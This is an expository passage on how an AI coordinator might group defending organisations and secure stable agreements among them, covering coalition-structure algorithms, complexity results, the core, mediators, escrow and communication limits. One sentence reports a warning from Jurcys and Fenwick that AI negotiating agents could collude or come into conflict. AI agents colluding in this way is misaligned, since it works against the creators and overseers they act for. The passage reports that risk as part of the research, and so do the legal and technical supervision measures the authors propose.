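SALDAE moves from one division to another by merging two groups or splitting one. It continues from the most valuable division it has found and keeps others in reserve in case it gets stuck. It runs several searches at once, one starting with everybody separate, one with everybody together and the rest at random points. This would help in the harbour, where merging step by step gets stuck at 12, but a search that starts with everybody together can reach 13 with a single split. Each time SALDAE finds a better division, it also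 examines the intermediate divisions on a route between the old best and the new one.

Taguelmimt and colleagues tested SALDAE on small problems by generating random group values for 4 to 20 members. They found the true optimum with an exact method and stopped SALDAE when the exact method finished. They ran SALDAE 2,000 times on each of ten distributions. It found the best division in 91.3% of runs when the values followed an exponential distribution, in which a few groups are worth far more than most, but in only 26% when they followed a bell curve. Its average across the ten distributions was 65.9%, compared with 17.4% and 6.5% for two earlier programs that can also handle large problems.

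The low figure for the bell curve is a fairly minor limitation, because when SALDAE missed the optimum there, its answers were still worth more than 99% of it. A more serious limitation is that all these percentages come from problems that exact methods can already solve.

For hundreds or thousands of members, nobody knows the best way to group them, so the researchers could only compare programs with each other. They scored each program by dividing its improvement over leaving everybody separate by the largest improvement any of the programs achieved. If three programs achieve improvements of 500, 450 and 400, they score 1, 0.9 and 0.8, whether the largest possible improvement is 510 or 5,000. SALDAE scored best in most of these tests, including one modelled on organising hundreds of disaster responders into teams, and tied with an earlier program in some others.

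Better engineering cannot close this gap when the values follow no pattern. Rahwan and colleagues describe a proof by Sandholm and others that no search can establish how far its best result is from the optimum until it has seen every group at least once, since an unseen group might be worth more than all the others combined. Seeing every group requires checking at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions. For 24 members, checking 8.4 million divisions guarantees finding one worth at least a twelfth of the optimum, and checking another 119 million raises the guarantee to a sixth. For 1,000 members, even the initial search is impossible, so a coordinator has to rely on regularities in the values.

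### Regularities that make the problem easier

One such regularity is that many members may be interchangeable. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, count two members as the same type if swapping one for the other never changes a group's value. They proved that a coordinator can find the best division in polynomial time if it knows the types and the number of types is fixed.

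Suppose a coalition has 20 identical patrol boats, 12 identical guard teams and 8 identical repair crews. Groups differ only in how many of each type they contain, so there are 21 × 13 × 9 = 2,457 possible groups. If all 40 members were different, there would be about a trillion. Dynamic programming needs fewer than a million comparisons for the three-type coalition. In general, the work grows as *n*^(2*k*) for *n* members of *k* types, so the method is only practical when there are few types. With 40 members and ten types, it would take about 10³² steps.

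The coordinator also has to know the types beforehand, and they can be hard to discover. In an example from Aziz and de Keijzer, every group with more than half the members succeeds and every group with fewer than half fails. Only one group with exactly half the members succeeds. Its members form one type, and everybody else forms the other. With 40 members, the coordinator would have to find that group among 138 billion of the same size. Real coalitions are rarely this difficult, and an equipment list would often show which boats are interchangeable.

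The problem is also simpler when members affect each other only through direct links, such as a shared fence or power cable. *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (Voice, Polukarov and Jennings, 2014) studies this case. In its simplest version, each link has a positive weight if the two members help each other and a negative weight if they get in each other's way, and a group's value is the sum of the weights of the links inside it. Twenty members have at most 190 links, so at most 190 weights replace about a million group values.

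If the network branches like a tree, with few loops, the computation grows in proportion to the number of members, as it would for terminal operators along a quay who deal only with their neighbours. The computation increases steeply with the network's treewidth *w*, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. The bound includes a factor of about *w*^*w*, which is 27 when *w* is 3 and 10 billion when *w* is 10. For networks in general the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but solutions are quick to check, even if the network can be drawn on paper without any links crossing.

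A short description of the values therefore doesn't always make the problem easy. Aziz and de Keijzer give an even simpler hard case, in which each member has a weight and a group succeeds if its total weight reaches a quota. For example, each organisation might supply some guards, with 100 guards needed to hold a site and a coordinator trying to hold as many sites as possible. Aziz and de Keijzer found a fast method that always achieves at least half the maximum, and proved that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. The difficulty arises when the organisations have exactly 200 guards between them, because holding a second site then requires splitting the organisations into two groups with exactly 100 guards each. In practice, a few spare guards would usually solve the problem.

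Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, studies random group values with a hidden pattern. A few special groups each add a fixed bonus to any larger group that contains it, and everything else is noise. The paper gives a proof that simple greedy methods very probably get close to the optimum in polynomial time, whereas standard exact methods need exponential time.

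The result is less useful to a coordinator than its title suggests. The greedy methods choose from a list of candidates that must already include the special groups. The proof also requires the noise to stay within a limit for every group at once, but its bound gives each group in a 20-member coalition up to a 1-in-1,600 chance of exceeding that limit. Such a coalition has about a million possible groups, so the bound allows hundreds of exceptions, and the argument works only for a short list. Putting all the members in one group would also collect every bonus in this model, because that group contains all the special groups.

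### Who supplies the values?

Exact methods assume that the table of group values is already complete, but someone has to estimate those values first. For twenty members, the table has 1,048,575 values. If a one-second simulation could estimate each value, a single computer would finish in 12 days. For forty members, it would take 35,000 years, and 10,000 computers would still take three and a half years. Each estimate may also take longer than a second, because finding out what a group of defenders could achieve means solving a team game like the ones in the previous section.

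The members could share the work of evaluating possible groups. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) describes a scheme in which each member evaluates groups that it belongs to. The members stand in an imaginary circle, and each one generates groups by counting around it in set steps. With six members, a pattern of two steps and then one gives member 1 the group {1, 3, 4} and member 2 the group {2, 4, 5}. With 20 members, an equal share is about 52,000 groups each. But each new member doubles the total number of groups, so with 40 members the equal share is 27 billion.

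A coordinator could instead learn the values from experience. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (Majumdar, 2026) assumes a record of which groups were active in each past episode and how well things went overall. If only *K* out of *m* candidate groups matter, the number of episodes needed to identify them grows roughly as *K* log *m*. For ten important groups among a million candidates, that is about 140 episodes, multiplied by a constant that depends on how noisy the records are.

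The records must allow the coordinator to tell groups apart. The guarantee for the paper's greedy method requires the correlation between any two groups' activity to stay below 1/(2*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of groups that matter. For ten groups, the limit is about 5%. Groups with members in common tend to be active together, so real records would often break this condition. *Bayesian Recovery for Probabilistic Coalition Structures* (2026) finds that the greedy method and a standard alternative both fail when candidate groups overlap heavily, and proposes another statistical method that works in some of these cases. Even so, defenders facing a new kind of attacker may have no relevant episodes except those from exercises.

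A general-purpose AI might do better by estimating values from what it knows about the organisations, as a human planner would. This avoids the giant table, but a search through trillions of divisions favours groups that the coordinator has overrated, and a more thorough search makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 groups are each worth 10, and the coordinator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The group with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 16. It would be sensible to test the leading candidates in exercises before relying on them.

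The table has a deeper problem when the attacker is intelligent. It assumes that a group's value does not depend on what members outside the group do, which Rahwan and colleagues say is true of many real problems but clearly not all. If the coast guard and the police protect their own sites well, the attacker may turn to the electricity company, whose value on its own then falls. To account for this, the coordinator would need a far larger table, with a separate value for each group in each possible division of the members. Members may also misreport what they can do or leave the groups the coordinator chooses, but those difficulties come from their incentives and not from the computation.

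### What the proofs of October 2026 change

Neither the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis nor the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes arbitrary group values easier to handle. Suppose every group is worth 0 except for one that is worth 1, and the coordinator can only learn a group's value by asking for it. Any group it skips could be the one worth 1. With 40 members, finding that group could take a trillion questions. A faster method for 3-SAT or a proof that P equals NP would not reduce that number, because the coordinator lacks information, not computing power.

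If a compact description, such as 190 link weights, determines every value, however, the coordinator has all the information from the start. It can quickly check whether a proposed division is worth at least, say, 500, so a practical fast method for 3-SAT would also determine whether any such division exists. Conversely, Voice and colleagues show how to turn a 3-SAT problem with *m* rules into a grouping problem with about *m*² members.

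The new algorithm is not practical, however. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does no better than trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind many practical solvers. These programs make tentative choices until they reach a contradiction, record which combination of choices caused it, and avoid that combination from then on.

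As with team games, the refutation removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't provide a faster method. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates hard problems with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A coordinator building a coalition of organisations that already trust each other would face the same task. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group, and the exponential time hypothesis used to imply that none could exist.

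How the proof was found may matter more to a future coordinator than the algorithm itself. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation on 16 October without human input. A coordinator with this ability could look for new methods suited to its members instead of choosing among published ones, but it could not count on success. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, though the batch still settled 372 major open questions.

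The same post says that none of those results brings anyone closer to settling P versus NP, and in early December the blog still advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't affect the guard example, where guaranteeing more than half the maximum was already NP-hard.

### Hard problems in practice

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what a capable agent can do. Critics such as the writer Ramez Naam had argued that interesting problems get harder so quickly with size that even a much smarter machine would gain only a little. Gwern replies that agents rarely need perfect answers to the hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities and a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest.

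Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects when they accumulate. Based on ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. A coordinator that plans slightly better than its opponent might benefit in the same way over a long series of minor attacks, but not if the first successful attack decides the outcome.

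The US government has already trusted a central computer with an NP-hard problem that affected many organisations. In 2016 and 2017, the Federal Communications Commission bought frequencies from television stations to sell to mobile networks. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other. Before lowering its offer to any station, the auction system had to check whether that station could still fit alongside the others. This check is an NP-complete problem, similar to colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

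The auction used a purpose-built solver called SATFC, which combined 3-SAT techniques with knowledge of the stations' locations. Its designers reported that in simulated auctions it settled virtually all of these questions within the short time allowed. When the solver ran out of time, the system treated the station as unable to fit and stopped lowering that station's price. A timeout could therefore cost the government money but could not put two stations on clashing channels. A coordinator for defenders could likewise keep the current groups whenever it fails to find a better division in time.

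The auction was easier than defence in two ways. The commission had a list of which stations would interfere with each other, so it did not have to estimate a value for every group. Also, nobody was trying to make the problem harder, whereas an attacker might. Gwern mentions quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but can be slowed down by an attacker who supplies data in an awkward order. A defender can reduce this risk by randomizing some of its program's choices, so that the attacker cannot predict which inputs will be slow.

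The essay's argument applies equally to the adversary, which doesn't need the best possible plan either, so defenders cannot assume that hard problems will protect them. But the grouping problem is easier for the adversary. If it is made up of 10,000 identical copies, it has only one type of member, and Aziz and de Keijzer's method could divide the copies into teams in about 100 million steps, which takes a fraction of a second. Human organisations differ in their equipment, staff and legal powers, so their problem is much closer to the hard case.

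A coordinator can narrow this difference by changing the problem, another of Gwern's ways around hardness. Warehouse operators paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Similarly, defenders could adopt the same radios, train to the same standard and give each other's crews the same legal powers, so that the coordinator has fewer types of defender to deal with. These changes take years of purchasing, training and legislation, and more computing power during an attack could not replace them.

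## Agreements that hold when defenders want different things

A coordinator's plan works only if the members carry it out. In the team games described earlier, members shared one payoff and had no reason to refuse. Firms and states have their own aims, so a member may do better by leaving its group or ignoring its instructions. The coordinator then needs a stable agreement, one that no member or group of members gains by leaving.

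Sometimes no stable agreement exists. Suppose three states, A, B and C, could seize a stock of computer chips from a common enemy. The chips are worth 1, and any two states can take them without the third. If all three share equally, each gets a third, so A and B do better by dropping C and taking half each. C can then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A, left with nothing, can then offer C an even split, and the bidding never ends.

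In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by acting alone. If the states receive *a*, *b* and *c*, a division is in the core only if *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* are each at least 1. Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the states would need at least 1.5 between them, but they have only 1. The core is therefore empty, and a faster computer could not find a division that doesn't exist.

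The states could reach a stable split only by changing the payoffs. If all three together could seize chips worth 1.5, half a unit each would be stable. Equal thirds would also be stable if any two states that left had to forfeit a third of a unit between them, because leaving would then get them only the two thirds they already had.

Other coalitions have stable divisions, though an equal split is not always one of them. In the harbour example from the previous section, the best grouping paired the coast guard with the electricity company, preventing 7 break-ins a year, and the police with the terminal operator, preventing 6. Suppose each prevented break-in is worth the same sum of money and partners can pay each other. If both pairs split their gains equally, the coast guard gets the value of 3.5 prevented break-ins and the police get the value of 3. Those two would then leave their partners,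 because together they could prevent 9. If the coast guard instead gets 5 of the 7 and the police get 4 of the 6, they already have 9 between them and gain nothing by leaving. No other group would gain by leaving either.

An attacker could still upset this division with a small bribe, because the coast guard and the police would lose nothing by switching. The coordinator can make bribery harder by giving the coast guard and the police 4⅔ each, the electricity company 2⅓ and the terminal operator 1⅓. Every group that might leave would then lose at least a third of a break-in's value by leaving, and no division of these gains makes that minimum loss larger.

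### Finding and checking stable divisions

A coalition of *n* members contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups that might want to leave. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) studies coalitions whose values follow from a short description, such as a weight for each link between two members. For these coalitions, checking whether a division is in the core is co-NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the core contains any division.

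In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. A group that would gain by leaving can prove that a division is unstable by naming its members and adding up their shares. An empty core also has short evidence, such as the three conditions that the three states cannot meet. But there is no known short proof, in general, that every group is content, so members may have to trust the coordinator's claim that a division is stable.

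Two of the results are more encouraging. The problems stay in the same complexity class even when working out one group's value means solving a hard scheduling or planning problem. They can be solved in polynomial time if the network of links is close to a tree.

The difficulty also depends on how the coordinator describes the coalition. In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm use a concise description that relies on the assumption that merging two groups never lowers their combined value. This description makes a given outcome quick to check, but deciding whether any stable outcome exists is still NP-complete, whether or not members can pay each other.

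Payments are not always possible, since a state cannot give an ally part of its own safety. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) proves that, when members cannot freely transfer their gains, a solver could decide whether the core is empty by guessing a division and then running a separate NP-type search for a group that would reject it. This upper bound on the problem's difficulty is above the class that Greco and colleagues found for transferable gains, but the paper doesn't prove that the problem is that hard.

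All these results concern the worst case. In practice, a coordinator could start with the groups that seem most likely to leave and find a division that satisfies them. It could then search for another group that would still gain by leaving, add that group to its list, and repeat. An attacker looking for members to bribe would run the same search.

Members may also leave one at a time for a group they like better. Suppose A wants to work with B, but B would rather work alone. B leaves whenever A joins, and A then follows B again. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that deciding whether a grouping without such departures exists is NP-complete.

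If every two members value each other equally, a stable grouping always exists. Each time a member moves to a group it prefers, the total value within groups rises by exactly what that member gains, so the moves must eventually stop. However, finding a stable grouping is PLS-complete, and no known method is fast on every input. Cohen therefore also considers approximate stability, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by moving.

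The worst cases arise only when values are very finely graded. If 20 members rate each of their 190 links with a whole number from −10 to 10, the total lies between −1,900 and 1,900 and rises by at least 1 with every move. The members must therefore stop moving within 3,800 moves, which a computer could simulate almost instantly. Groups of members could still leave together.

### Instructions that members have reason to follow

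A member can also stay in the coalition but ignore its part of the plan. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The two drivers are a team facing an adversary, a third player with one move that is always its best.

The payoffs could describe two services that share responsibility for a gate. Each can either guard the gate or hold back to protect its own property. The first number is the first service's payoff, given the adversary's best move.

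| | Second service guards | Second service holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First service guards | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First service holds back | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A coordinator that maximized only the total payoff would tell both services to guard, for a total of 12. But each service gets 7 instead of 6 if it alone holds back. If one holds back, the total falls to 9, and if both do, it falls to 0. Without a coordinator, the best the services can reliably do is each guard with probability 2/3, for an expected total of about 9.33.

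The paper proposes a co-opetition equilibrium, in which the adversary's strategy is its best reply to the team's plan and no team member can gain by departing from its private instruction. The coordinator is a correlation device in the sense used earlier, but it can only draw from plans that members want to follow.

Half the time, the best such plan for the gate tells both services to guard. The rest of the time it lets one of them off, each with probability 1/4. A service told to guard can infer that its partner is guarding with probability 2/3. Obeying gives it an expected 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and holding back gives it 7 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 4.67, so it gains nothing by disobeying. A service that is let off knows that its partner is guarding, and gets 7 instead of 6 by staying away. The team's total payoff averages 12 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/2 = 10.5.

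If the coordinator told both services to guard any more often than this, a service would do better by holding back. The instructions must also stay private, because a service that knew its partner was guarding would always hold back.

The paper defines the price of ignoring heterogeneity as the team's payoff in its best co-opetition equilibrium minus its payoff when a plan that averages away its members' differences breaks down. In the gate example, these payoffs are 10.5 and 0, so the price is 10.5. The price grows without limit as *m* increases in a family of similar games, where a member that holds back alone gets *m*, its partner gets *m* − 5, and each gets *m* − 1 if both guard. The gate example has *m* = 7.

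Part of this growth comes from raising the stakes, since the team loses everything in the original game too. The total loss also requires both members to disobey at once. If one noticed the other's absence in time and went back to guarding, the team would still get 2*m* − 5.

When *m* is large, respecting the members' separate aims barely lowers the team's average. With *m* = 105, the coordinator has to excuse one of the services only about one day in 51, and the team averages 207.9 out of a possible 208. Ignoring the members' aims could reduce that average to 0.

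Finding such plans can be much harder than the gate example suggests. The paper proves that finding even one co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (the kind defined at the start) in a two-player game. A co-opetition equilibrium always exists, but no known polynomial-time method finds one. Finding the best equilibrium for the team is NP-hard, even in a zero-sum game with two team members and one adversary.

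Without an adversary, the coordinator could use linear programming to find the best plan that members would follow. With an adversary, each member's reasons to obey depend on the probabilities of the adversary's moves, which depend in turn on the team's plan. The conditions for obedience then contain products of unknowns, so they are no longer linear. The gate example avoids this because the adversary's best move never changes.

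Linear programming works again under the paper's "consistent constraints" condition. If a member switches actions, the change in the team's payoff must be a fixed positive multiple of the change in the member's own payoff. Shared goals meet this condition, and so does giving members fixed but unequal percentages of the team's payoff. The gate example does not, because when a service holds back while its partner guards, the service gains 1 and the team loses 3.

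A contract could make the gate meet the condition. If the services agreed to split their total equally, one that held back alone would get 7 and hand over 2.5, leaving each with 4.5. Guarding would then be better for both. A sharing rule could turn a hard planning problem into an easy one, but only if something makes the service with 7 hand over the money.

### A coordinator that acts for its members

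A coordinator can also secure cooperation by making decisions for its members, even when joining is voluntary. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5. Without a coordinator, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

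Now suppose each player can also sign up with a mediator that chooses for it. If both sign up, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one signs up, the mediator defects for that player. If its partner has signed up, a player earns 2 by signing up and 0 by defecting. If its partner acts alone, the two options earn the same. A player therefore never does worse by signing up than by defecting.

Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the general theory. Their mediator lets each player send it a message from a list, and it has a joint strategy for every possible set of players that do. Players that send nothing act for themselves. A mediated equilibrium is a strategy for the mediator that gives no player a reason to stay out if all the others join. Ivanov and colleagues report Monderer and Tennenholtz's results that a single message, "act for me", is always enough and that in symmetric games some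 mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff.

The gate example is symmetric, so a mediator can get the full 12. If both services sign up, it has both guard, and each gets 6. If only one signs up, the mediator makes that service hold back, and the other gets at most 2. But the mediator must be prepared to weaken the gate's defences to punish a service that stays out, while a real attacker is looking for such a gap. Members may doubt that a coordinator built to protect them would do this.

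*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a milder method, in which the mediator doesn't need to threaten anyone. Each player submits a move and states whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for moves that raise the total payoff of the players who gave permission without making any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit "defect" with permission to change it, and the mediator switches both to "cooperate". If one withholds permission, the other's defection stands, so neither can exploit the other.

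Some mediators can also prevent groups from breaking away. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) compare mediators with different information and prove that a natural class of them can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups in a very wide range of games. But a mediator could not settle the dispute between the three states, because if two of them left, it would control only the third, which has no way to stop the others.

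The theory also assumes that a player who signs up cannot then act differently. A bank can guarantee this for payments it makes automatically. A police force might give a coordinator remote control of its patrol boats, but the crews could still switch off the engines.

### Bargaining and enforcement

Finding terms that everybody prefers to conflict is a different task from making members keep to them. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post on AI coordination, a commenter argued that dividing the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that countries only go to war when they disagree about who would win, because otherwise they would agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war. Wei Dai replied that enforcement is usually the bigger problem.

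His example has two countries that both know A would win a war with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. Alternatively, B could surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control. Neither agreement is safe for B, even though both countries already know everything relevant about each other and the terms.

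A coordinator can help a lot with bargaining. In the gate example, each service wants to be the one that holds back, and a random draw settles the dispute fairly. Whether better bargaining is enough depends on what members gain by breaking their word.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies a case in which it is not enough. In its model, firms replace workers with AI to save on wages, but the laid-off workers spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue. Suppose there are ten firms, and each automated task saves its firm 6 but cuts spending by 10, with the loss spread evenly across all ten. The firm that automates loses only 1 of that spending, so it gains 5 per task. If all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves 6 but loses 10, and ends up 4 worse off.

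Suppose AI negotiators bring the ten firms together at no cost, and all promise to hold back on automation. Each would still gain 5 per task by breaking its promise, whatever the others did. Private instructions worked at the gate because each service's best move depended on what its partner was doing. Here a firm's best move is always to automate, so no instructions can give it a reason to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the main obstacle is the incentive to defect rather than the cost of negotiating.

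A smaller group of firms could still benefit from an agreement if it held. If seven of the ten firms form a group, each task a member automates saves that firm 6 and costs the seven a combined 7, so they do better by holding back together even if the other three automate. But each of the seven could still gain 5 per task by cheating. In a version of the model where each further task is harder to automate, a seven-firm agreement would remove two thirds of its members' excess automation if they kept to it.

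The firms also cannot see how much their rivals have automated, so they cannot write a contract that depends on it. Automation is expensive to reverse, so later punishment may not undo the damage. Cheating is harder to notice when there are many firms.

Defenders can face similar incentives, since a company that secures its computers pays the whole cost while its allies share the benefit. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether real firms would break such a deal. Its main model has only one round, and members that deal with each other for years may keep promises to protect future cooperation. AI inspectors might also be able to check things that rival firms can't currently see.

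In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that AI agents negotiate licences and payments for creators, partly because agents would make small deals cheaper to arrange. They warn that the agents could fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, so they also propose legal rules, technical protocols and institutions to supervise the agents.

### Contracts, deposits and inspections

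Members can make promises more reliable by attaching money to them. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study payments that a member receives only if it follows the agreed plan. One way to arrange this is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until someone checks what the recipient did.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each player puts 0.5 in escrow for the other to collect by cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 0.6. A player that defects alone gets 1 but pays 0.5 to its partner and collects nothing, so it ends up with 0.5. Each player has reason to offer up to 0.6, because it would lose that much if the other defected.

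Liu and colleagues prove that when members interact in pairs, such payments can support the plan with the highest total payoff. Twenty members need at most 380 promised payments, one in each direction for every pair. The paper also gives a fast method for finding a plan and payments that are nearly stable, although the plan may not be the best one.

These payments have a loophole, because a member might gain by withdrawing its own promises and then breaking the plan. Liu and colleagues close it with a mediator that combines the payments and instructions into one legally binding offer, which each member must accept or refuse as a whole. They prove that in any finite game, such offers can support any plan that maximizes total payoff, without outside money.

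This result assumes that a member who refuses expects the worst treatment the others could give it. The paper describes that threat as not credible. The result also covers only members who refuse individually. Two of the three states could still turn down the offer together and share the chips between themselves, unless some authority could forbid or penalize their deal.

Binding contracts need a court that can seize assets or force coalition members to act. Companies in the same country usually have such a court, but rival states generally do not. A court may deter a power company from breaking an agreement, but it may work too slowly to restore the missing protection during an attack.

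Escrow needs less power over the members because they have already handed over the money. It still requires a holder that no member can rob or pressure, and a reliable way to tell who broke the agreement. If a firm would gain 5 by cheating and inspectors would catch it one time in four, the deposit must exceed 20 to deter it, since 20 × 1/4 = 5. If AI inspectors caught four cheats in five, a deposit just over 6.25 would be enough. Better monitoring therefore allows smaller deposits, which lets poorer members make believable promises.

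Inspectors need access to the relevant buildings, computers or records, and somebody has to act on what they find. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority can force firms to disclose their payroll and purchasing records, which rivals cannot do. Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it causes other firms. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be 9 per task, which would turn a firm's gain of 5 from automating a task into a loss of 4. This remedy requires a government with the power to tax all the firms, but it doesn't require the firms to promise each other anything.

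Deposits are also less effective when members expect to lose to the adversary. If a state thinks its deposit has an even chance of being worthless after the attack, the threat of forfeiting it is half as strong, so the deposit would have to rise from 6.25 to 12.5. The defenders who most need a reliable agreement may therefore be the least able to secure one with deposits.

States without a common court could let the coordinator enforce their agreement by giving it control of their deposits or equipment. The coordinator would need that control before an attack began, and a member that could easily take back control could also break the agreement.

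## What the coordinator must learn from its members

To plan, a coordinator needs to know its members' aims, costs and strengths, and the members hold most of that knowledge. The earlier examples assumed the value of each group and the payoffs at the gate, but in practice the members would have to supply these figures. This can go wrong in two ways. First, an honest member may have far more to report than it can put into words. Second, a member may have a reason to lie, even if it has only one number to report. AI helps much more with the first problem than with the second.

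### Too much to report

Suppose two terminal operators want to divide forty pieces of protective equipment, such as cameras, pumps and generators. The value of one piece can depend on the others, since a camera is useless without power and a second generator may add little to the first. An operator's full preferences therefore consist of a value for each of about a trillion possible bundles.

Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, however cleverly the questions are chosen, finding the division with the highest total value can take as much communication as one member's complete list of values. This holds even if everyone answers honestly and computing power is unlimited. Accepting a worse division doesn't help much. With two members, giving everything to the member that values the whole set more always achieves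 at least half the maximum, but guaranteeing more than half takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items.

For example, suppose each operator gets 1 from any bundle of more than 20 items and 0 from any bundle of fewer than 20. Some bundles of exactly 20 are worth 1 to it and others 0, in no particular pattern. The best total is 2 if some bundle of 20 is worth 1 to the first operator and the remaining 20 items are worth 1 to the second, and 1 otherwise. As in the earlier search for one valuable group among 40 members, the operators cannot rule out any of the 138 billion bundles of 20 without discussing it. Nisan and Segal put the minimum communication for 40 items at about 16 gigabytes, which would take a typist 164 years.

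Two AI systems could exchange 16 gigabytes in minutes, but sending the minimum data needed to find the best division of 100 items would take about 3 billion years, even at a trillion bits a second. The operators would also need to know what to send, and no organisation has worked out what it could do with each of 138 billion sets of equipment. Nisan and Segal consider communication a worse bottleneck in practice than computation, because programs could already find the best division of hundreds of items once they had the bids.

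The theorem allows members' values to follow any pattern, but some common patterns need much less communication. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, the coordinator can find the best division by adjusting one price per item, which means 40 prices instead of a trillion. If each item is worth less to a member the more items that member already has, finding the best division can still take exponential communication. But the coordinator can guarantee half the maximum total value by handing out the items one at a time to whichever operator reports the larger gain, which takes only 80 numbers. If all the items are identical, it can get close to the best division with very few bits. Standard equipment would therefore shorten members' reports as well as making them easier to group. Items that only work together, such as a camera and its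 battery, could count as a single kit.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Members may also disagree about what the coalition should aim for and how likely various outcomes are. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies *N* agents who discuss *M* objectives, each starting from its own beliefs. They agree when, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for any objective differ by at most *ε*. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of discussion needs on the order of *MN*² log(1/*ε*) bits of communication. The agents are already honest and perfectly rational, with unlimited computing power, so a smarter AI could not get below this bound.

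For a coalition with a short list of objectives, though, the bound is small. With 20 members, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 33 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the list is enormous, for example if members try to agree on a score for every situation that might arise.

The *N*² may also overstate how much communication a coalition with a coordinator needs. The proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), adds up the bits exchanged over all pairs of agents. Twenty members form 190 pairs, but a coordinator that collects one report from each member and sends one result back to each handles only 40 messages.

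Reaching agreement can require far more than this minimum. For agents with limited computing power, the running time of Nayebi's method grows exponentially with the number of possible states of the world. Nayebi recommends agreeing on fewer objectives, delegating some decisions and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. Defenders could follow this advice by agreeing only on what to do if someone attacks the substation, since they can accept the same plan without having identical beliefs.

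A coordinator would also start with knowledge from its training. In the discussion of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a LessWrong post summarising this work, Nayebi argued that an AI's initial training does not get around the bound, because the bits count wherever they come from. A commenter agreed but replied that training on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) already supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. The coordinator could learn from public text what generators and patrol boats do, and ask members only about their own circumstances.

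### When a member gains by misreporting

Suppose a port police force owns a surveillance drone that a terminal operator wants to buy. The drone is worth *c* to the police and *v* to the operator. Each side knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile if *v* is greater than *c*. This is true half the time, and the average gain in those cases is 1/3, so a coordinator that knew both values could produce an expected gain of 1/6.

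A coordinator that doesn't know the figures has to ask its members for them. It might order a sale whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, at a price halfway between the two. Suppose the drone is worth 0.8 to the operator, which expects the police to be honest. The operator gains 0.16 on average if it reports 0.8, but 0.21 if it reports 0.53, because the lower price more than makes up for the sales it misses. The police have a similar reason to exaggerate their cost.

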